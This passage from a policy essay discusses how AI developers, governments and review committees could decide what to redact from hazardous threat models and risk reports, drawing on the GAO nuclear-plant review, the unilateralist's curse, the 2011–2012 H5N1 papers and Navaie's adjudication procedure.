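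This arrangement resembles having a public version and a full version of one document. Anyone can object that the public outline leaves out a kind of attacker, and plant managers can plan against the exact figures in the full version. But citizens have to trust that those figures are realistic, and plant owners have a financial reason to want them low, since they must pay for more guards with each additional attacker assumed.

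In 2003, after the September 11 attacks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its definition of the threat that nuclear plants must defend against. Its threat assessment staff drafted recommendations from intelligence about terrorists, then changed some of the recommendations after taking comments from the nuclear industry. Several changes matched the industry's objections. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that this made it appear that the staff had based changes on what the industry thought it reasonable and feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat itself.

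GAO did not claim to prove that industry pressure caused the changes. A plant's private guards can't be expected to defeat an army, so somebody has to decide where their responsibility ends. But GAO argued that the people who assess the threat should not also negotiate with those who pay for the defence. It recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for deciding what to include.

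GAO's staff could read restricted material, and they managed to publish all this without revealing how many attackers a plant must be ready for. They described who recommended what, who objected and whether the final version moved towards the objection. An auditor with access to the full threat model for the power operator could do the same:

> The safety team's first draft covered two types of attacker. After comments from the product team, the safety team removed one type and raised the danger threshold. The company's records contain no security reason for either change.

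This would greatly help the public judge whether to trust the test. The group would learn only that the developer once worried about someone else. To write it, the auditor would need the earlier drafts and the comments on them, which a developer doesn't provide when it shares only the final unredacted version.

The EU Code contains a rule similar to GAO's first recommendation. Under its standard arrangement for managing risk, a developer assigns a senior manager to support and monitor that work, and this manager cannot also be responsible for research or product development. Small companies can use a simpler arrangement. An auditor could check from the drafts whether the roles are separate in practice.

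### Objections to sharing with governments

Government agencies also fail to keep secrets. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, the WannaCry attackers used one of them to disrupt organisations around the world, including British hospitals. A developer could reasonably doubt that a state emergency office would protect a threat model better than an intelligence agency protected its own tools.

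Sharing with more authorities makes this worse. Suppose that four governments each let ten officials read the paragraph on newcomers' mistakes, and that each official independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 33%, compared with about 10% for one government. If nobody else has read the paragraph and a leak does as much harm as publication, sharing with four governments adds $0.66 million a year in expected damage, while sharing with one adds $0.19 million. If only one of the four employs somebody who could find the flaw in the threat model, sharing with the other three adds $0.47 million a year in expected damage and no benefit.

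Developers should send each authority only what its job requires. An emergency office has to know that a serious incident has happened and who might be in danger, but it doesn't need the marking scheme for a test. Officials who do need hazardous details can often read them on the developer's premises, as the Illinois law allows for auditors. The EU Code refers to giving the AI Office "access" to the report through a secure channel that the office chooses, so officials may not each need their own copy.

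A government might also use a threat model to attack someone. The same government may protect power companies at home and plan to disable those abroad. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and military use. The state AI laws limit who may see reports on internal use, but they don't similarly limit what another agency may do with a report it receives.

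For most of a threat model, though, the added danger is small. A government with professional hackers learns little from a paragraph on what beginners get wrong. The danger is greater with details that would be new even to experts, such as an unrepaired weakness in a model's safeguards or the shortcut past step 2. The developer can fix such a weakness, or report it to the affected company, before telling the government. It can also ask officials to promise in writing to use the material only for safety, although an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they had kept that promise.

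Many authorities lack people who could judge what they receive. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and Illinois' to its emergency management agency, and neither is likely to employ virologists. New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) credits with almost a decade at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation. That experience would help the department judge a threat model about the power operator, but not one about a pandemic.

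New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so regulators there can hire specialists without competing for money from the state's general budget. A cheaper solution is to use specialists who already work elsewhere in government. NNSA's experts could evaluate a nuclear threat model and the UK institute a biological one, then give a general regulator a verdict it can act on. The regulator would have to trust the specialists, but it would not need to hold the hazardous document.

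A developer regulated by several governments may face rules that differ or conflict. For example, American law might forbid it to show European officials something it learned from NNSA. The EU Code allows redactions that national security laws require, but the AI Office would then lack the information it is least able to reconstruct. If the published versions of a document differ, an attacker might also use one to fill gaps in another.

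Much of this is manageable because the regimes overlap. The three states allow the same grounds for redaction, so a developer can publish one redacted document in all of them. Maheshwari and colleagues offer a single format for reports on internal use, meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU. They suggest that signs of danger from insiders go mainly to regulators in confidence, which would keep the most sensitive part out of every public version. METR has published a sample safety framework, based mainly on the EU Code, that developers can adapt. All three states can also accept incident reports made under a suitable federal standard. Illinois would also let developers comply with an equivalent federal regime, including outside audits, instead of its whole law.

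No federal regime of that kind was in place by October 2026, and the state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and that these could include California's and New York's. A developer would still be sensible to keep the text it redacts for five years, so that it could produce the original if a court struck down the duty and a later law restored it.

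## Who should decide how much is disclosed

California, New York and Illinois let the developer decide what to redact, as long as it has a permitted reason. Often no one else reviews that decision. An outside reviewer, a government body or a mixed committee could decide instead, and each would tend to make different mistakes.

### Four candidates

The developer knows the most. It ran the tests, knows what it has already published, and can tell which harmless-looking passages would be dangerous together. It can also decide quickly. At the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants thought developers should at least produce the baseline risk models, which outside evaluators could then challenge or extend. But a developer also benefits from hiding a weak test. Navaie warns that without a proper procedure, the exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective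 opacity". Even Anthropic, which makes these decisions for itself, thinks third parties should probably eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, though it doesn't say the same about redactions.

An outside reviewer has no product to protect and may have seen how several developers handle the same problem. Workshop participants favoured independent evaluators, ideally drawn from a pool, and thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. But the reviewer depends on the developer for access, and she may not be invited back if she insists on publishing an embarrassing passage. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a topic for research. This would prevent the developer from choosing someone lenient.

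A government body may know things that neither of them can. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a real group is recruiting engineers to attack the power operator. The developer's guess of two attempts a year would then be too low, and a detail that looked safe to publish might not be. A government can also punish a developer that ignores its decision. Some workshop participants wanted governments to coordinate the sharing of risk scenarios and incident reports.

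Officials have reasons to keep too much secret. They will take the blame if an attack follows publication, but hardly anyone will blame them for a mistake that went unnoticed because the text was withheld. In the 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine believed that nuclear secrecy let a security elite make policy without public scrutiny. They pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Governments can also give in to industry, and the GAO feared this had happened with the threat model for nuclear plants.

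A mixed committee could combine the developer's knowledge, the reviewer's independence and the government's access to intelligence. Navaie proposes a small one, and the United States has used a large one for biology. Committees are slow, and a broad membership gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. Workshop participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines many independent models, but noted that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk.

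Workshop participants pointed out that people who disclose a risk before a fix exists may face legal or reputational consequences, and suggested protecting those who disclose in good faith. Without that protection, even the members of a well-chosen committee would have a personal reason to withhold information.

One compromise is for the developer to propose redactions and a committee to settle the disputed ones. This keeps the committee's workload manageable, but it works only if someone outside the developer can raise a dispute.

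### When any one holder can publish

More than one developer may hold the same hazardous detail. Suppose five developers independently discover the shortcut past step 2 of the attack on the power operator, and each has to decide whether to publish it. All five want to do what is best for the public. Publishing would in fact do more harm than good, but each developer has an independent 10% chance of judging otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

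1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the example is selfish or especially careless, but the most optimistic of the five decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more optimistic its most optimistic member is likely to be. The *Progressive* overrode the judgement of the governments that knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. There were probably only four, and each had chosen to keep the secret.

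If the five developers voted and accepted the majority's decision, at least three would have to make the same mistake. The chance of that is about 0.9%:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

The curse also works in reverse, when any one developer can block publication. Suppose five developers hold a useful detail that is safe to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The detail then has a 41% chance of staying secret. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

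| Rule for publishing | Harmful detail wrongly published | Useful detail wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how much more damage wrongful publication does than wrongful withholding. If harmful and useful details are equally common, requiring four of five votes to publish is better than requiring a simple majority only when wrongful publication does more than nine times as much damage. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only when it does more than 729 times as much. That might be true of a detail that could help start a pandemic, but it is unlikely for a paragraph about newcomers' mistakes.

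These figures apply if the five make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same expert, they will all be wrong whenever he is, and every rule in the table gives a 10% chance of error.

People who hold the same hazardous information often can't vote on whether to disclose it, because they don't know who the others are. For such cases, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone acting for the common good becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. One way to follow it is to ask what it would mean to be the only person in favour. In one version of their model, someone deciding alone should act whenever her estimate of the benefit is above zero. If two people could act, each should do so only if her estimate is at least about half a standard deviation above zero. With four people, the threshold rises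 to a full standard deviation.

Talking to the other holders is simpler, and it may reveal why they disagree. But Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing the information may itself be the step in dispute. If a developer describes the shortcut to four rivals to ask whether to publish it, four more companies know about it. The developer could instead ask whether they would publish an unexpected route into a fictional operator, without describing the route, but their answers would be less useful.

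A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The objection has some force when others who have the information have selfish reasons to keep it secret, because the principle assumes that everyone is trying to serve the public. If four companies keep quiet about a flaw in a test they all use, their silence is poor evidence that publishing would be dangerous, and a fifth company shouldn't defer to them.

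### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, the editors of *Science* and *Nature* asked a mixed US government committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), for advice on two papers. Two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had submitted his to *Nature*. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the NSABB has 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, and 15 federal agencies and departments take part without a vote.

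In December 2011, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, but thought journals could publish them without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the main reason was the risk of misuse, which the board judged to outweigh the expected benefits to science and public health. The board still wanted the world to learn that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain until then. Its chair said the board did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them.

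*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that by then Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Redacting the methods could therefore reduce the data hazard but not the attention hazard.

After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, 22 scientists and public-health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The authors revised their papers and clarified their findings, and the US government asked the board to look again. On 29 and 30 March, the members read the new versions, questioned the authors, and considered unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing. They then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods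 and conclusions in Fouchier's after further scientific clarification.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons for the split vote.

| Question | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they seemed to be both |
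| Would publication help public health? | Yes, it could improve the monitoring of outbreaks and preparation for a pandemic | Perhaps, but not soon, because the virus might change differently in nature and monitoring was too weak to use the findings |
| What would withholding the details do? | It could damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic | Cooperation is essential, but publication was unlikely to bring its full benefits in the near term |

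The most important disagreement was about a factual question, what the altered viruses could do, even though both sides had read the same paper and heard the same briefings. A developer's committee could split in the same way over whether a paragraph would help a group at step 3, and more evidence might settle that better than another vote.

The board's recommendation also depended on its voting rule. Exactly two-thirds of those voting supported publication. If the board had required four-fifths, or had let any member block the paper, it would have recommended withholding it.

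The official reason for the reversal was that the revised papers looked less dangerous and more useful. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns also said the board couldn't make redaction work, because it had no good international mechanism for sending the details to those who needed them and no agency was willing to take on the job. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the original plan was to give the details to certain authorised researchers. But nobody had settled who would qualify, who would check them, or how an American body could restrict the findings of a Dutch laboratory. In March, the board said there was still a "critical need" for such a mechanism and that many of the obstacles were legal.

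The two explanations are compatible, and together they make the reversal weaker evidence about the danger than it seems. In December, the board thought it could choose a middle option. By March, it had to choose between publishing the details and withholding them even from the health officials who might need them. Some members who voted to publish might have preferred redaction if it had been workable. The minority also saw the need for a way to share the details, which was one of the few points on which all 18 members agreed.

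A developer could avoid this position by preparing to share the full version before it has anything urgent to withhold. It would need to choose the reviewers, sign the confidentiality agreements and test the secure storage in advance. The board similarly said that scientists and officials should deal with such hazards early in the research, not when a paper is ready for publication.

The dispute lasted about half a year. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. That delay may be acceptable for two scientific papers, but Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next report could come out before a dispute that long was settled.

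The votes also did not settle who should decide next time. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but did not end the pause until a year later. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, found that there was still no consensus on how to oversee research that someone could misuse.

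### Navaie's adjudication procedure

Navaie's procedure is meant to make such decisions smaller and easier to challenge. Each proposed restriction goes to a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named external reviewer. If the research will be used to justify releasing a model, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

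The committee fills in and signs a five-part template. The invented threat model includes the statement that step 3, understanding the system, is the hardest. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme would restrict that statement, while Navaie's default would publish it. Suppose the developer asks ten people with the attackers' background to sketch an attack, and eight of them guess that step 3 is the hardest.

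| Part of the template | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse it, how, and on what scale | A small group could use it to decide whom to recruit; two attempts a year |
| How plausible and harmful this is | One group in five would learn something new, which might raise its chance of success from 1.0% to 1.1%; expected harm of $0.4 million a year |
| Whether a milder measure would work | Yes: publish the statement but withhold the pages explaining what makes the step hard |
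| Disclosure level | 1, public with redactions |
| When to reconsider | After 12 months, or sooner if the operator replaces its system |

The third entry resolves most of the dispute, since nobody has to choose between publishing everything about step 3 and publishing nothing. The committee then adds an entry to a public log:

> This version is Level 1 and withholds supporting detail on the hardest step. That decision will be reconsidered in 12 months, or when the operator replaces its system. The lead researcher, the safety reviewer and the outside engineer signed it.

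The real entry would name the committee's members. Navaie expects named people to reason more carefully than an anonymous institution, and critics would know whom to argue with. But a thief could also use the names to find out who has read the hazardous pages, so the members need good security of their own.

Anyone can challenge the decision through a public channel, on three grounds. The retired engineer could argue that the restriction is too broad or that the threat model doesn't support it. She could object that the committee wasn't independent enough, perhaps because the outside expert used to work for the developer. Or she could point out that the 12 months have passed. A second committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must be new. If it has four members, two of the original three could sit again and tie the vote, so a developer would do better to require a majority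 of new members.

She would have to make her first argument without seeing the withheld pages. She could learn from the log what kind of material is missing, but not whether the committee also withheld something harmless by mistake. The second committee could check for such mistakes even if she hadn't asked.

The template also needs a sixth entry, for what outsiders would lose if a detail were restricted. In this example, publishing the statement could let the engineer notice that the developer tested the wrong step. On the same assumptions as in the paragraph on newcomers' mistakes, that would be worth $1 million a year, more than twice the expected harm. Navaie's preference for publishing partly makes up for the missing entry, but a committee that wrote down only the harm could easily restrict a detail whose benefits were larger.

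The procedure also does not specify how the committee votes. If each of the three members had an independent 10% chance of error, a committee that decided by majority would wrongly publish about 2.8% of harmful details. If a restriction required all three signatures, any one member could force publication, and that share would rise to 27%. If any one member could impose a restriction, the committee would wrongly withhold 27% of safe details.

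A larger gap is that the committee meets only when someone proposes a restriction. If the author of a threat model thinks the shortcut past step 2 is harmless, no committee sees it before publication, and the unilateralist's curse applies again. The developer could close the gap by having a second person, who understands how attackers plan, read every draft and send anything doubtful to the committee.

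Nobody has shown that the procedure works in practice. Navaie describes the wider code it belongs to as a well-specified proposal, not a validated intervention. In a trial, researchers scored eight published papers against the code but did not test how committees handle hazardous material. Developers also have a commercial reason not to adopt the code alone, since they would accept delays that their rivals avoid. Navaie suggests that conferences, funders or regulators could impose such rules on everyone.

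### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's current policy gives most of the authority to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve each risk report and have the final say on whether its assessment is adequate. They then send the report, with internal reviewers' comments, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy doesn't specify who decides on individual redactions.

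| | Navaie | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a redaction | A committee that normally includes an outsider | Not specified; two executives approve the report |
| Who can object | Anyone, through a public channel | Employees who see the full version, the trust, and outside reviewers if there are any |
| What the public learns | The level, the kind of material, the review date and the committee's names | That a redaction exists and usually a brief reason |
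| When the decision is reconsidered | On a set date or when a condition is met | No set date |

Anthropic limits the two executives' control over whether a report counts as significantly redacted, because the board or the trust can also decide that it does. Letting one party act alone works well here. A mistaken judgement leads at worst to an unnecessary review, which takes some time and exposes the report to a few more readers, while failing to identify a significantly redacted report could leave the public relying on conclusions it can't assess.

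The trust approves reviewers and can request reviews. It and the board must also approve the report itself if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. But the policy doesn't let the trust restore a redacted passage. If the trust thinks the public should know whether the virology tests covered the hardest step, it can have a reviewer check, but the executives would still decide whether to disclose the answer.

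Employees are the other check, but Anthropic recently reduced the number who must receive the unredacted report. Before July 2026, it was to go to all staff with regular clearance. Now it must go to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely. The change lowers the risk of a leak, but it means fewer people can notice when the public version omits something important. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, but a redaction can be unwise without breaching it.

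Anthropic could adopt parts of Navaie's procedure without handing over the final decision. Giving each safety redaction a review date would take very little work. A public channel for challenges would take more, but Anthropic could restrict challenges to redactions that affect a stated conclusion and have one outside expert examine those.

### Whether a developer should be able to veto a review

METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of its May 2026 review, although Anthropic did not do so. There are reasonable arguments for a veto. A reviewer may not realise that a sentence gives an attacker the last detail he needs, because she doesn't know everything the developer has published or what its other reviewers have written, and publication can't be undone. A nervous developer may also refuse a review if it can't block publication, and a review subject to a veto is better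 than no review.

Letting a developer veto a review's publication gives it much more power than the hazard usually requires. A developer that is worried about one sentence can remove that sentence. It needs to block the whole review only if disclosing the conclusion, or the fact that a review took place, would be dangerous, which should be rare.

A veto also makes favourable reviews less informative, because the developer could commission several and publish only the best. Suppose half of all risk reports are sound, and a competent reviewer endorses 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. If the developer hires one reviewer and she endorses its report, the report has a 75% chance of being sound. If it hires three who work independently and publishes only one endorsement, the chance falls to about 60%. Announcing each review before it begins would prevent this, since readers could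 then ask what happened to the other two.

Anthropic's policy for reviews of its risk reports is already narrower, because it stops reviewers only from disclosing confidential information. Disputes are still possible, because its examples of confidential information include a model's architecture, cost and size. A reviewer who thinks Anthropic spent too little on preparing a model for a test might need one of those facts to make her case.

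The table shows how a right limited to preventing misuse would apply to a review of the power operator's threat model.

| Sentence in the review | Could the developer remove it? |
|---|---|
| "Volunteers mistook the blue panel for the controls." | Yes, because it would help the group |
| "The test is too small to support the conclusion." | No |
| "We put the expected damage at about three times the developer's figure." | No |
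| "The developer spent only two days preparing the model." | No, although a right that also covered trade secrets might allow it |
| "Attackers could skip step 2." | Yes, until the operator has closed the shortcut |

The last sentence is the strongest argument for going further than an ordinary redaction, because even a marked gap in the discussion of step 2 might lead the group to look for a shortcut. The developer could reasonably ask to delay the whole review while the operator fixes the problem, but the delay should have an end date so that it can't become a veto. If the operator needs longer, the reviewer could publish the rest without mentioning step 2.

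The developer should also have a deadline for requesting changes, perhaps two weeks, after which the reviewer may publish. She should mark each ordinary redaction and say whether it is material. If she disagrees with one, someone other than the developer has to decide. A new committee like Navaie's could do this, and while it deliberates the reviewer could publish the review without the disputed sentence.
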